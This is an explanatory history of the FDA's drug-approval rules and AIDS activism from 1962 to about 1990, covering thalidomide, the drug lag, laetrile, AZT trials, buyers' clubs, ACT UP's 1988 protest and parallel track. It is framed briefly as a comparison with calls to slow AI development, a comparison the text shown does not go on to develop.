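# AIDS activism against FDA caution, and whether AI's would-be beneficiaries could fight a slowdown the same way

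## Drug approval and AIDS before 1987

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, people with AIDS in the United States campaigned for faster access to experimental drugs. The best-known group was ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power), which activists founded in New York in March 1987. Its members argued that the slow approval of AIDS drugs was killing people. Their main target was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a drug. The FDA changed several of its rules, and some of the same activists later asked for stricter evidence. Opponents of a deliberate slowdown in artificial intelligence now argue similarly that delay will kill patients whom AI would have helped to cure. How far the comparison holds depends a good deal on the system the AIDS activists faced, which was about 25 years old and already had many critics.

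### How a drug reached the market

In 1985, a company with a promising compound first tested it in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving the drug to people, the company needed investigational new drug (IND) status, which meant sending the FDA its animal results and a plan for the human tests. An IND let the company supply an unapproved drug, normally only to patients in a trial.

Human testing ran in three phases. According to the National Academies' *Clinical Research and Drug Regulation*, phase 1 trials typically looked at safety, phase 2 at whether the drug worked, and phase 3 at how it compared with standard therapy. The Heritage Foundation's *Red Tape for the Dying*, a think-tank paper hostile to the FDA, put phase 2 at several hundred patients, phase 3 at hundreds or thousands, and the whole sequence at two to ten years. Treatment Action Group (1995), an AIDS research group that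 ACT UP members had formed in 1992, cited an industry figure of one approval for every five drugs that entered human testing.

The larger trials usually had a control group. Investigators randomly gave some volunteers the drug and the rest a placebo (an inert lookalike) or the existing treatment, and kept both patients and doctors from knowing who had which. Randomizing makes the groups alike on average, and blinding stops hopeful doctors from seeing improvement that isn't there. But some sick people go without the new drug. The statistician A. Bradford Hill thought a doctor could accept this only if he honestly did not know which treatment was better. Jonas Salk believed his polio vaccine worked and, as the National Academies recount, opposed a placebo trial of it as a "fetish of orthodoxy" that would leave more children paralyzed.

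After phase 3 the company filed a new drug application, and the FDA's review commonly added two years or more. Hardly anyone outside a trial could get the drug until the FDA approved it, after which any doctor could prescribe it for any purpose.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Much of this system dated from 1962. Before then, the FDA worked under a 1938 law, which Congress passed after a sulfa drug in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Manufacturers had to file evidence of safety, and they could start selling if the FDA did not object within sixty days. The agency could not demand proof that a drug worked, and hardly anyone supervised tests on people, as the political scientist David Seidman explained in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977).

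In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, according to *50 Years Ago* (Clarke, 2012). Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, held up the application because reports of nerve damage worried her. Meanwhile, the drug's link to birth defects, typically deformed limbs, came to light abroad. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the worldwide toll at more than ten thousand.

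Thalidomide also harmed some babies in the United States. More than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets went to 1,200 American doctors, and about 20,000 patients took them. Seidman counted ten deformed babies whose mothers got the drug from domestic sources. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) gives 17 American cases, presumably including some whose mothers got the drug abroad.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices with modest success, but after thalidomide his bill passed both houses unanimously. Under the Kefauver-Harris amendments, a company needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a drug, where previously the agency's silence had been enough. The company also had to file an investigational new drug application (IND) before testing the drug in humans, and to supply "substantial evidence", from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", that the drug did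 what the label claimed.

That last requirement, proof of effectiveness, was an odd response to thalidomide, whose effectiveness had never been in question, as Edgar and Rothman (1990) pointed out in *New Rules for New Drugs*. The Cato Institute (2024), which favors lighter regulation, cites drug researchers who believed the new law would not have kept thalidomide off the market. They may be right about the animal tests of the day. But the American babies were harmed by tablets that doctors handed out as research samples, and the investigational new drug (IND) rules brought that distribution under control.

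The paperwork grew accordingly. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to the FDA for one product in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, and about 72,000, in 167 volumes, for its anesthetic ketamine in 1968.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by approving a bad drug or by delaying a good one. Statisticians call the first a type 1 error and the second a type 2 error, and any rule that makes one rarer tends to make the other more common.

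In a hypothetical case, a disease kills 10,000 people a year, and a new drug might prevent one in five of those deaths. If the drug works, two more years of testing would mean 4,000 avoidable deaths. If it is useless and poisonous, immediate release would kill 500 people before the FDA pulled it. With a one-in-five chance that the drug works, waiting would lead to 800 deaths on average (a fifth of 4,000) and immediate release to 400 (four fifths of 500). Immediate release would lead to fewer expected deaths as long as the chance of success is above one in nine. If the poison were three times as deadly, waiting would lead to fewer expected deaths with a one-in-five chance of success.

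A death counts the same in the sums whether a harmful drug or a delayed one causes it, but the political effects differ. Doctors can trace each of the 500 poisonings to a tablet, and the families can testify. The other 4,000 people die of their disease, as do 16,000 whom the drug would not have saved. The estimate of 4,000 may be sound, but nobody can tell which people they were. The economist Alex Tabarrok and other later critics of the FDA call these statistical victims the "invisible graveyard".

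Officials responded to the victims they could see. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for refusing to approve a drug, and Edgar and Rothman observe that there were no prizes for approving one, however good it turned out to be. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that his agency could not find any congressional hearing in its history into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing approvals were too frequent to count.

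But the example treats the odds of success as known, when before the trials they are mostly guesswork. Early release can also keep researchers from ever learning the odds, because people who can get a drug from their own doctor have little reason to join a trial and risk getting the placebo.

### The drug lag

By the early 1970s two academics had tried to measure the harm done by delay. One of them, William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs introduced in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971. The United States lagged well behind, and the gap became known as the "drug lag". Wardell reviewed the medical evidence on most of the drugs missing from the American market and concluded that Americans should generally have had them. British patients had suffered some extra side effects, but he judged that the benefits easily outweighed them.

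Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist, worked from sales and prices instead. According to Seidman's summary of his 1973 study, the amendments saved consumers roughly $100 million a year in spending on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300 million to $400 million by reducing the flow of new drugs and information, and about $50 million by weakening competition. The net loss was $250 million to $350 million a year, and Peltzman wanted Congress to repeal the amendments. He was much more tentative about safety, but thought the law had so far neither prevented much harm nor held back any extraordinary advance.

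Critics also pointed to the number of innovative new drugs, which fell from about 50 a year in 1955–60 to 17 a year in 1965–70, according to a 1985 Cato Institute article. Their cost figures are less reliable. The same article puts the cost of a new drug at $24 million by 1976, while Edgar and Rothman report that critics spoke of nearly $100 million in the 1970s. In both accounts, development time rose from a couple of years to about ten.

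The FDA mainly replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant. Its officials told a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that the flow of truly significant drugs had held steady for 22 years. Beckman, who interviewed executives at eight drug firms for a doctoral thesis, also found no observable effect on the existing downward trend between 1963 and 1967. Peltzman's model, however, allowed for the earlier decline, and he said that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list of important drugs showed a significant drop.

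In 1974 Richard Crout, who ran the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, conceded to senators that some drugs available only abroad offered gains in effectiveness, safety or convenience, and said that any lag in important drugs was an inevitable result of the legal standards. FDA staff told Seidman that one skeptical official had been able to block new heart drugs more or less alone, and that the agency had approved none between 1968 and 1972.

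Practolol, a British heart drug that Peltzman named at the hearings, suited some asthma patients who could not tolerate the American alternative, but it later turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining. Its maker withdrew it from general use. Some drugs did reach the United States late, and the delay harmed some patients. It is much less clear whether the 1962 law did more harm than good overall, and an economist on the staff of a government review panel concluded that the available evidence could not settle the question.

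Wardell wanted to keep the approval system but release drugs earlier to doctors and hospitals equipped to monitor them. Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits introduced a similar bill for "conditional release," and the idea returned in the AIDS years as accelerated approval. But the drug-lag debate was still an argument among experts about harms and benefits. Edgar and Rothman note that nobody in it was urging that patients decide for themselves among untested drugs.

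### Laetrile

Some cancer patients were urging exactly that. Laetrile is a form of amygdalin, a compound in apricot pits that releases cyanide, and its promoters sold it as a cancer treatment. In 1970 the FDA allowed a foundation to test it in people, then reversed itself because the animal evidence was poor and the study plan raised questions. Supporters took the reversal as proof that the government was suppressing a cure. By 1978 more than 70,000 Americans had reportedly taken laetrile, according to the National Cancer Institute.

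The campaign to legalize laetrile had organized political backing. In a law review article from the late 1970s, Block traced its main lobby, the Committee for Freedom of Choice in Cancer Therapy, to the right-wing John Birch Society. By 1979, 17 states had legalized laetrile, while bills had failed in 14 others. Federal law still barred shipments across state lines, so patients sued. An appeals court sided with them in 1978, reasoning that "safe" and "effective" have no meaning for people who will die of cancer regardless of treatment.

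The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979). Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that a drug is unsafe for a dying person, as for anyone else, if no possible benefit offsets its dangers. He reasoned that doctors often cannot tell who is terminal except in retrospect, and that a patient who gives up a real treatment for a useless one may lose the chance of recovery. He added that an exemption for the dying was for legislators to decide, and that patients could still get experimental cancer drugs through the investigational route.

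The scientific evidence also went against laetrile. *A Clinical Trial of Amygdalin (Laetrile) in the Treatment of Human Cancer* (Moertel, Fleming and colleagues, 1982) reported on a trial sponsored by the National Cancer Institute, in which 175 patients could be assessed. It found no substantive benefit and several cases of cyanide toxicity. One tumor shrank, for ten weeks, and within seven months of the end of intravenous treatment the cancer had progressed in every patient. The trial had no control group, but the results were so poor that it hardly needed one. Laetrile use in the United States then declined.

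The case was almost ideal for defenders of the FDA, because desperate patients had demanded a worthless drug. It also set an unhelpful precedent for the next group of patients. The courts would not read an exception into the rules, so these patients would have to get the rules changed. However, one of Marshall's arguments would be weaker against them, because it assumed that patients had a legitimate treatment to abandon.

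### AIDS by 1987

People with AIDS had no approved treatment for the underlying disease until March 1987, when the FDA approved AZT, the first drug against HIV, the human immunodeficiency virus. HIV attacks CD4 cells, the white blood cells that coordinate much of the immune response. A healthy adult has roughly 500 to 1,500 of them in each cubic millimeter of blood. Without treatment, the count usually falls over several years, during which the person may feel well. Below about 200, germs that a healthy body keeps in check can kill. Doctors call the resulting illnesses opportunistic infections.

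AIDS is the late stage of this process. The federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC) identified it by the illnesses that signal a badly weakened immune system. The CDC's *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome (AIDS) Weekly Surveillance Report* (1984) covered the 7,699 American cases reported by the end of that year. About 61 percent of the patients had *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection, and about 28 percent had Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that often shows as purple patches on the skin. Some had both. Nearly half of all the patients had already died.

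The World Health Organization had recorded 48,139 American AIDS cases by the end of 1987, according to *AIDS Cases Worldwide Up 56% in 1987, Health Group Reports* (Los Angeles Times, 1988). The CDC (1988) had counted 56,212 cases and more than 31,400 deaths by mid-March 1988. Both case counts were too low, presumably in large part because reports arrived late. *AIDS cases and deaths, by year and age group*, a table compiled after 1999, gives about 71,600 diagnoses and 41,300 deaths through the end of 1987.

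In the same table, total deaths by the end of 1987 are close to total diagnoses by the end of 1986, about 42,500, and the previous two years show a similar one-year gap. This suggests that a typical patient lived for roughly a year after diagnosis. Testing a drug took two to ten years, so most people with an AIDS diagnosis would die before any drug then entering trials reached the market.

Investigators can shorten the wait for results by using a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as a blood count or tumor size that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. For HIV, the CD4 count was an obvious candidate, since a drug might raise it within weeks, while a difference in deaths could take a year or more to appear. But a drug can improve the surrogate without helping the patient. In 1989, a large trial of heart-rhythm drugs found that they suppressed irregular beats, as intended,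 but that patients taking them died at a higher rate than those who weren't.

An early approval therefore calls for a confirmatory trial, a later study to check that the drug really helps patients. These trials are easier to require than to finish, because by then the company is already selling the drug and patients can get it without risking a placebo.

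## From AZT to the protest at the FDA, 1987 to 1988

Jerome Horwitz, a researcher in Michigan, made AZT in the 1960s as a cancer drug. It was meant to stop tumor cells from copying their DNA, but it did nothing for mice with leukemia. In February 1985 a scientist at the National Cancer Institute found that it blocked HIV in the test tube. HIV must copy its genes into DNA before it can take over a cell, and AZT resembles one of DNA's building blocks. When the virus's copying enzyme builds AZT into the new strand in place of that block, the strand stops growing.

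Nineteen patients took the drug in a first safety study that began that July, and over six weeks it kept the virus from replicating in 15 of them. John James, a former computer programmer, published the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News* in San Francisco. Based on these results, he told readers in May 1986 that an "effective, inexpensive, and probably safe" treatment already existed, and that their doctors might be able to get it in about two years.

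James also worked out how many people would die during a two-year delay. He estimated 10,000 deaths in the coming year, with the number doubling every year. When deaths double every year, each year's toll is about as large as that of all earlier years combined, so if a drug arrives two years late, about three quarters of the deaths up to that date will have happened during the delay. This was the drug-lag argument again, now addressed to the people who were going to die.

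He was right that AZT worked, at least for a while, but it turned out to be expensive and not especially safe. Early results of this kind had already misled people. French doctors had given a drug called HPA-23 to four patients for fifteen days and reported that it seemed to hold back the virus. Wealthy Americans, including the actor Rock Hudson, went to Paris for it. The drug harmed the blood and liver, some patients had to stop taking it, and it never became an AIDS treatment.

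### The AZT trial

The larger AZT trial started in February 1986 and was due to run until December, according to Time's *A Ray of Hope in the Fight Against Aids*. Some of its 282 patients had AIDS and had recently survived a first bout of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. The others had advanced "AIDS-related complex", the term doctors then used for illness from HIV that fell short of the definition of AIDS. Investigators grouped the patients by CD4 count and randomly gave 145 AZT and 137 a placebo. The trial was double-blind, and everyone was to take a capsule every four hours for 24 weeks.

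In September an independent monitoring board reviewed the results so far and concluded that it would be unethical to keep anyone on the placebo. Margaret Fischl of the University of Miami and her colleagues reported in *The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987) that 19 patients on the placebo had died, against one on AZT. Opportunistic infections had developed in 45 patients on the placebo and 24 on AZT. CD4 counts rose in the AZT group, but in the patients with AIDS they were back to their starting level after 12 weeks. Only 27 of the 282 patients had completed 24 weeks of treatment when the trial stopped. The investigators had shown that AZT kept very sick people alive for some months, but not how long the benefit lasted, and by 1993 that gap had become a serious problem for the drug's supporters.

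The side effects were severe. About a quarter of the patients on AZT became anemic, and a fifth needed blood transfusions. The companion paper, *The toxicity of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987), also reported that most of the AZT group developed enlarged red blood cells within weeks. A doctor who saw routine blood counts could presumably have guessed who was on the drug.

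Some patients in Miami opened their capsules to find out whether they were taking AZT. They found that AZT tasted bitter and the placebo sweet, so the manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome, made the placebo bitter too. Others took their pills to chemists or pooled them with other volunteers. Blood tests suggested that few people in the placebo group had obtained AZT. Sharing the drug would have made the two groups more alike, so it cannot explain a difference of 19 deaths to one.

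Mathilde Krim, a cancer researcher who co-chaired the American Foundation for AIDS Research, had called the trial "an insult to morality" at a New York demonstration that summer. She thought researchers could compare treated patients with the medical records of similar patients from before the drug, instead of using a placebo group. Douglas Richman, who ran the San Diego arm of the trial, later made a good case for the placebo group. AZT had no effect on infections for the first six weeks, and none on survival for even longer, while its side effects were obvious. Without a placebo group, he argued, researchers would probably have concluded that the drug was toxic and useless, and abandoned it.

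### Approval and price

The FDA approved AZT in March 1987, about two years after the first laboratory result, without a phase 3 trial. Itzhak Brook, who chaired the advisory committee, cast its only vote against. He accepted that the benefit to very sick patients outweighed the harm, but nobody knew the long-term effects. He also worried that doctors would prescribe the drug to infected people with mild symptoms or none, as some soon did, although there were no data on such patients.

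Burroughs Wellcome priced AZT at $8,000 to $10,000 a year and would not disclose its profit margin. A federally funded researcher had invented the compound, and government scientists had helped show that it worked against HIV. Many patients could not afford the drug, and many others could not tolerate the original dose, which doctors later found to be unnecessarily high.

The approval also disrupted the trials of other drugs. Researchers could no longer ethically give a placebo to patients with advanced AIDS, so they had to rewrite their plans to compare each new drug with AZT. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which ran the government's AIDS trials under Anthony Fauci, had promised to enroll 1,000 patients by the start of 1987 but had enrolled 350 by April.

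### Treatment INDs

The FDA had long let doctors request experimental drugs for dying patients case by case, a practice called "compassionate use". In May 1987 it issued a rule that made this a formal program, the treatment IND. A company could now supply an unapproved drug to patients outside its trials, and charge them for it, if the disease was serious or immediately life-threatening and no satisfactory alternative existed. The company had to continue its controlled trials and pursue full approval. Doctors who prescribed the drug had to keep records and report bad reactions.

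The rule set a low standard of evidence. For an immediately life-threatening disease, the commissioner could refuse treatment use only if the evidence failed to show that the drug "may be effective" or showed an unreasonable added risk. Edgar and Rothman thought this excluded only treatments so poor that a doctor might be guilty of malpractice for recommending them. FDA commentary on the rule indicated that drugs for people with HIV who had not yet developed AIDS could also qualify.

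The program hardly reached anyone, though it seemed to offer much of what AIDS activists wanted. One drug went to only ninety people, according to The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control*, a report from late 1988 that sympathized with the activists. The main reason was that only a manufacturer could realistically start the process, and manufacturers had little to gain. They could charge no more than their costs, and charging at all allowed the FDA to inspect their accounts. They also feared that injured patients would sue and that volunteers would leave their trials. Patients who did get a drug needed close medical supervision, which private insurers and Medicaid, the public program for poor people, generally did not cover.

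A rule that let companies release experimental drugs early was not enough, because the FDA could not make them do so.

### Underground drugs and buyers' clubs

Many people with AIDS sought treatments without waiting for permission. In 1985 patients and their friends discovered that Mexican pharmacies just over the border sold ribavirin, an antiviral drug, for two dollars a box. Couriers were soon smuggling it past US customs along with isoprinosine, a supposed immune booster. One of the smugglers was Martin Delaney, a San Francisco business consultant who had once taken an experimental hepatitis drug that cured him but permanently damaged the nerves in his feet. The researchers judged that drug too toxic and ended the trial, but Delaney thought the cure was worth the nerve damage.

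In October 1985 Delaney and others launched Project Inform to study the drugs patients were already taking. American Journalism Review describes his plan for a "guerrilla" trial in which 400 volunteers would take ribavirin with or without isoprinosine. Project Inform became better known for its advice. Although its founder smuggled drugs, its newsletter gave conventional scientific advice in 1987, telling readers to distrust personal testimonials and to ask who had run a study, where it had appeared, how many patients it included and what controls it used.

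By then Project Inform listed ten buyers' clubs in the United States, and others in Vancouver and London. The clubs imported unapproved drugs in bulk, sold them cheaply and passed on information about them. Two of their most popular products were dextran sulfate, which couriers brought from Japan, and AL-721, which BeyondTHC describes as an Israeli egg-yolk extract. The clubs protected their customers from worse dealers, but researchers later found that the body absorbs hardly any dextran sulfate taken by mouth, and AL-721 never showed a convincing benefit.

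In a March 1987 *New York Times* article, the playwright Larry Kramer accused the FDA of withholding eight drugs, including AL-721 and ribavirin. Only one of them, ddC, became an approved AIDS drug. Although Kramer was writing before the evidence was in, and was arguing that patients would gladly serve as guinea pigs, one in eight is a poor record for drugs whose absence was said to be killing people.

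In July 1988 the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, told a hostile audience at a gay and lesbian health conference in Boston that patients could now import unapproved drugs for their own use. They could bring in up to three months' supply, in person or by mail, if they named a supervising doctor. The policy covered every disease, even those with good treatments, but it did not extend to commerce. When a Canadian company tried to promote mail orders of dextran sulfate, the FDA blocked it. Young told a reporter that he would not be the commissioner who robbed dying people of hope. An official in the government's AIDS program suggested that he had gone "temporarily insane".

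Underground use could also do direct harm. Project Inform later supplied a plant protein called Compound Q for unauthorized trials in California. The FDA began investigating in June 1989, after reports of bad reactions and one death, according to Citeline's *COMPOUND Q UNAUTHORIZED AIDS TRIALS*.

### Trials run by doctors and patients

Community doctors and patients had more success with aerosol pentamidine, an inhaled drug meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. Researchers in NIAID's trials program rated it a high priority in February 1987 but did not begin recruiting patients until June 1988. In the meantime, activists including Michael Callen asked Fauci to issue guidelines recommending the drug. He refused because no data showed that it worked. Callen went back to New York and told his colleagues they would have to test it themselves.

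His colleagues were the board of the Community Research Initiative, which people with AIDS and their doctors had opened in May 1987. In San Francisco, a similar network of doctors, the County Community Consortium, ran a trial that compared three doses of pentamidine, with no placebo group. Doctors gave out the drug and collected the data during ordinary appointments. NIAID refused to fund the trial, so the manufacturer and the University of California paid for it.

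The FDA examined the data from both groups, inspected the New York offices and approved the drug for this use in 1989. It had never before approved a drug solely on evidence from community-run research. This is probably the best example the activists had, because pentamidine worked, people died of a pneumonia it could have prevented, and the official trials were very late. But most of the delay came from NIAID and its negotiations with the manufacturer, not from the FDA.

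### How ACT UP worked

Kramer helped start ACT UP, which began the month the FDA approved AZT. Chapters soon formed outside New York, each independent and usually without formal leaders. *All in Good Time*, a timeline in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, records that 700 people marched on Wall Street in March 1988 and police arrested 111 of them. That spring, 50 chapters held nine days of coordinated protests.

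The New York chapter was the most influential. By the end of 1988 more than 150 members came to its weekly meetings, and it had a budget of $300,000. In a survey of 413 New York activists, 80 percent were men, 78 percent were white and 35 percent had done some postgraduate study. Most did not have HIV, although many had lost friends to it. More than half had taken part in demonstrations before they joined.

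David Barr, a lawyer and member, told Michigan Public (2019) that the first demonstrations were just a release for anger, and that members then began to see them as a useful tactic. They studied the drug system so they could say exactly what should change. Iris Long, a pharmaceutical chemist with twenty years' experience, taught the newcomers. Mark Harrington, who had studied German critical theory at Harvard and was writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing the words he did not understand. The list grew into a fifty-page glossary for members. Harrington and Jim Eigo, who came from the arts, became two of the group's main experts on clinical trials.

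It helped that many of these people were confident and well educated, and that gay men in the big cities already shared newspapers, organizations and doctors. Someone with heart disease who wanted to organize would first have had to find other patients.

### October 11, 1988

ACT UP and its allies chose the FDA because it was the agency that stood most directly between patients and drugs. To prepare members, the New York chapter produced an "FDA Action Handbook" of some 35 to 40 pages, with a history of the agency, a guide to the approval process, a chapter of drug "horror stories" and an account of who could not get into trials. Its media committee sent reporters a press kit in advance and arranged interviews. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* recounts an organizer's later remark that they sold the event almost like a Hollywood film.

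The protest followed a display of the AIDS memorial quilt in Washington, so many activists were already in the city. On October 10, they held a mock trial outside the federal health department. The next morning they surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. Some wore lab coats with bloody handprints, and some lay on the ground with cardboard tombstones behind their heads. Others lined up with placards naming their home states so reporters could find someone from their own state to interview. Peter Staley, a 27-year-old former bond trader with HIV, climbed onto the front of the building and taped up a banner with ACT UP's slogan, "Silence = Death". Protesters broke a few windows, and six of them briefly got inside.

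Estimates of the crowd range from 1,000 in Fight Back's *Seize Control of the FDA* to about 1,500 in the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs*, published the following week, reported about 150 arrests. Most later accounts put the number between 175 and 180, and one gives 200. The David Wojnarowicz Foundation, named after an artist arrested that day, gives 176, which is precise enough to suggest an actual count. The protesters certainly disrupted the agency, but activists' frequent claim that they shut it down may be overstated, since FDA employees spent part of the day photographing them from the windows.

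ACT UP made five main demands:

- Patients should get access to a drug as soon as phase 1 trials had shown it to be safe and there was a theoretical reason to think it worked.
- Researchers should stop using double-blind placebo trials in people with AIDS, and test new drugs against approved drugs or against each other.
- The FDA should not accept trials that forbade volunteers to take drugs preventing opportunistic infections. One doctor recalled a patient in tears because a trial of AZT would not let him take aerosol pentamidine.
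- Trials should be open to all the affected groups, including women, people of color, drug users and people with hemophilia.
- Medicaid and private insurers should pay for experimental treatment.

The demand for open trials reversed an older idea in medical ethics. After several scandals, regulators had treated research as a burden and tried to shield vulnerable people from it. Researchers commonly excluded women because a drug might harm a fetus, and drug users because they seemed unreliable or had other substances in their blood. For someone with no good treatment, exclusion meant losing the only chance of a new one. Exclusion was also poor science. According to The Nation, investigators had not tested AZT in drug users, and many drug users later tolerated it badly.

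The FDA defended placebo trials as the fastest way to find out whether a drug worked against a disease with no known cure. Eigo replied that such trials were failing in practice. He said three large ones had recently collapsed for lack of volunteers, and that people who did join were secretly taking other drugs. If he was right, the choice was sometimes between an imperfect trial and no usable trial.

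### How delay became a cause of death

Hundreds of protesters at the FDA represented the usually anonymous victims of delay. They chanted that 52 people would die that day (about 19,000 a year) and asked the agency how many it had killed. Their tombstones attributed deaths to decisions somebody had made and left out the virus. The inscriptions included "I got the placebo", "AZT wasn't enough" and "Dead from lack of aerosol pentamidine". Wojnarowicz's tombstone was for a person of color who had been "exempt from drug trials".

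Kramer put this idea most harshly, comparing officials to Nazi doctors because he saw similar results, though he conceded that their intentions were different. On this view, neglect can be a kind of killing. Black, Latino and other activists in ACT UP's Majority Action Committee wore shirts reading "We die – they do nothing". The Gotham Center's *The majority of people dying of AIDS were people of color* reproduces the shirts' fine print, which listed the FDA, Congress and both of that year's presidential candidates among those responsible.

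The chants badly exaggerated the harm the FDA itself had caused. The agency's caution could kill a patient only by keeping from them a drug that would have helped, and very few of the 52 daily deaths can have happened that way. The FDA had approved AZT quickly, the delay with pentamidine mostly had other causes, and most of the drugs in the buyers' clubs did not work. The activists had a better case with ganciclovir, which the FDA was slow to approve although it appeared to prevent blindness from a viral eye infection, but that drug saved sight more than lives. An FDA spokesman said that there were no promising treatments to release, which was too sweeping but not far wrong.

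"I got the placebo" has a similar weakness. It fits the AZT trial, in which the placebo group did much worse, but not suramin, another drug that blocked HIV in the test tube. Suramin appeared to cause adrenal failure in several patients and may have hastened some deaths, so a patient would have been better off on a placebo.

The slogans worked anyway, because they gave reporters a person, a grievance and an agency to blame. In *AIDS Activists Pave the Way* (Highleyman, 2021), ACT UP veteran Gregg Gonsalves recalled a "narrative that the FDA was killing us", in which the answer was to go faster.

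ACT UP's official position was more moderate. A spokesperson said the group was not asking for drugs without proof of safety or efficacy: "We are simply asking the FDA to do it quicker." Harrington told The Nation he wanted drug companies to be more accountable to the public. This set ACT UP apart from conservatives who wanted to repeal the 1962 efficacy requirement and were glad to have AIDS activists as allies.

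The official position does not obviously fit the first demand, because a drug that has only passed phase 1 has no proof of efficacy and barely any of safety. The two are compatible if access is separate from approval, so that patients can take an unproven drug while the trials continue. But the trials still need volunteers, and Ellen Cooper, who headed the FDA's antiviral drug division, argued that early and widespread access would slow or even halt them. Delaney answered in 1988 that restriction was already ruining the trials, since desperate people lied, bribed their way in and dropped out when they learned they were on the placebo. He argued that if people could get the drug elsewhere, those who still volunteered would follow the rules. Both predictions were plausible, and nobody had tested either. ACT UP members soon worked Delaney's answer into a proposal called parallel track.

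### Subpart E

On October 19, eight days after the protest, Young announced faster procedures for drugs against life-threatening and severely debilitating diseases. The procedures became known as Subpart E, after their place in the federal regulations.

A company could now meet FDA reviewers early and agree with them on the design of its trials. If the phase 2 results were good enough, the FDA could approve the drug without phase 3. Reviewers would weigh the remaining risks against the severity of the disease and leave some questions about safety and dosage until the drug was on sale. The FDA might also do some of the technical work itself, such as developing laboratory tests. It expected to cut the usual three to seven years by a third to a half.

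The protest cannot have been the only cause of the rule, although some later accounts present the rule as its direct result. The rule grew out of a request from a White House task force on deregulation under Vice President George Bush, and Young said he had been working on it for four years. Donald Abrams, an AIDS doctor in San Francisco, pointed out that it mostly formalized what the FDA had already done for AZT. The protest may have affected the date of the announcement. The presidential election three weeks later, in which Bush was a candidate, may also have affected it, although Young denied that.

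The National Gay and Lesbian Task Force, a civil rights organization, objected to the new procedures and called their announcement a media event for the Bush campaign. It wanted the FDA to expand the treatment IND program instead. Under that program, trials had to continue and the company could charge only its costs. After approval, the company could set its own price, which was a real concern after AZT. Jeff Levi, who headed the task force, warned that once a drug was on the market there would be "little control over how it is dispensed", and the group feared that testing might stop.

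Delaney complained that the FDA had offered far too little: "We got a nickel when we needed a dollar." Krim thought the proposals were sound but noted that they came with no significant money. Representative Henry Waxman, a liberal Democrat from Los Angeles who chaired the House health subcommittee, worried about the evidence. He said smaller, faster trials would identify only the drugs that were obviously helpful or obviously dangerous. The FDA would have to monitor all the others after approval, but its staff had fallen from 8,000 to 7,200 under President Reagan.

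## Parallel track and accelerated approval, 1989 to 1992

The 1988 rules could shorten the wait for approval, but many people with AIDS would still die before the FDA approved anything new. For them, ACT UP proposed a parallel track, in which patients who could not join a drug's controlled trials would get the drug through their own doctors while the trials continued. This was a form of expanded access, which means giving an unapproved drug to seriously ill people outside a trial.

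Activists first presented the idea of a parallel track to NIAID's researchers in April 1988. Anthony Fauci took the usual scientific view that nothing should compete with the trials, because a clear answer would help more people in the end. Conversations with ACT UP and Martin Delaney changed his mind. If parallel track accepted only people who could not join a trial, it need not take volunteers away from the trials. It might even improve the trials, if Delaney was right that the remaining volunteers would follow the rules.

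In June 1989 Fauci endorsed parallel track in a speech in San Francisco. He had not warned the FDA, most of the researchers he funded or his own superior. Jeffrey Levi, who had criticized the 1988 rules as head of the National Gay and Lesbian Task Force, later interviewed the participants. In *Unproven AIDS Therapies* (1991), he describes Fauci and the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, as competing for the activists' support. Young promptly told a reporter that he had pushed parallel track "as much as Tony has". At Representative Henry Waxman's hearing on July 19, the administration took a position very close to ACT UP's.

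### Who would qualify

In August 1989 a wide range of AIDS organizations signed a joint statement for an FDA advisory committee. They wanted a drug to qualify as soon as researchers had found a tolerably safe dose range and some preliminary evidence that it worked. This was a little stricter than ACT UP's demand of the previous October, which had asked only for a theoretical reason to think so. Parallel track would be open to people who:

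- had a condition with no standard treatment;
- could not tolerate the standard treatment;
- were getting worse on it;
- needed other medicines that the trial forbade without good medical reason;
- lived too far from a trial;
- were too sick to take part in one.

Some activists rejected these limits and thought anyone should be able to take an experimental drug, even a person who qualified for a trial. Neil Schram, who chaired the AIDS task force of a gay and lesbian physicians' group, replied that people who were doing well on AZT had a proven alternative, and that patients could not choose intelligently among untested drugs.

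William Schultz, a lawyer with the consumer group Public Citizen, supported parallel track but suggested testing it by asking whether it would let companies distribute laetrile. Laetrile might pass an early safety trial, so a program that required only evidence of safety would allow it. The requirement for preliminary evidence of efficacy was supposed to keep such drugs out, although an early trial with no control group can make a useless drug look promising.

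The government's May 1990 draft policy kept most of the activists' criteria. *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS* (Nichols, 1991) lists the policy's requirements for companies. A company had to show reasonable evidence of safety and promising evidence of efficacy, though less evidence of efficacy than a treatment IND required. It needed enough information to recommend a starting dose, and enough of the drug to supply both the trials and the parallel track. The FDA had to have approved the plans for the phase 2 trials, and those trials had to start enrolling patients no later than the parallel track did. The company also had to estimate how much the parallel track would reduce trial enrollment.

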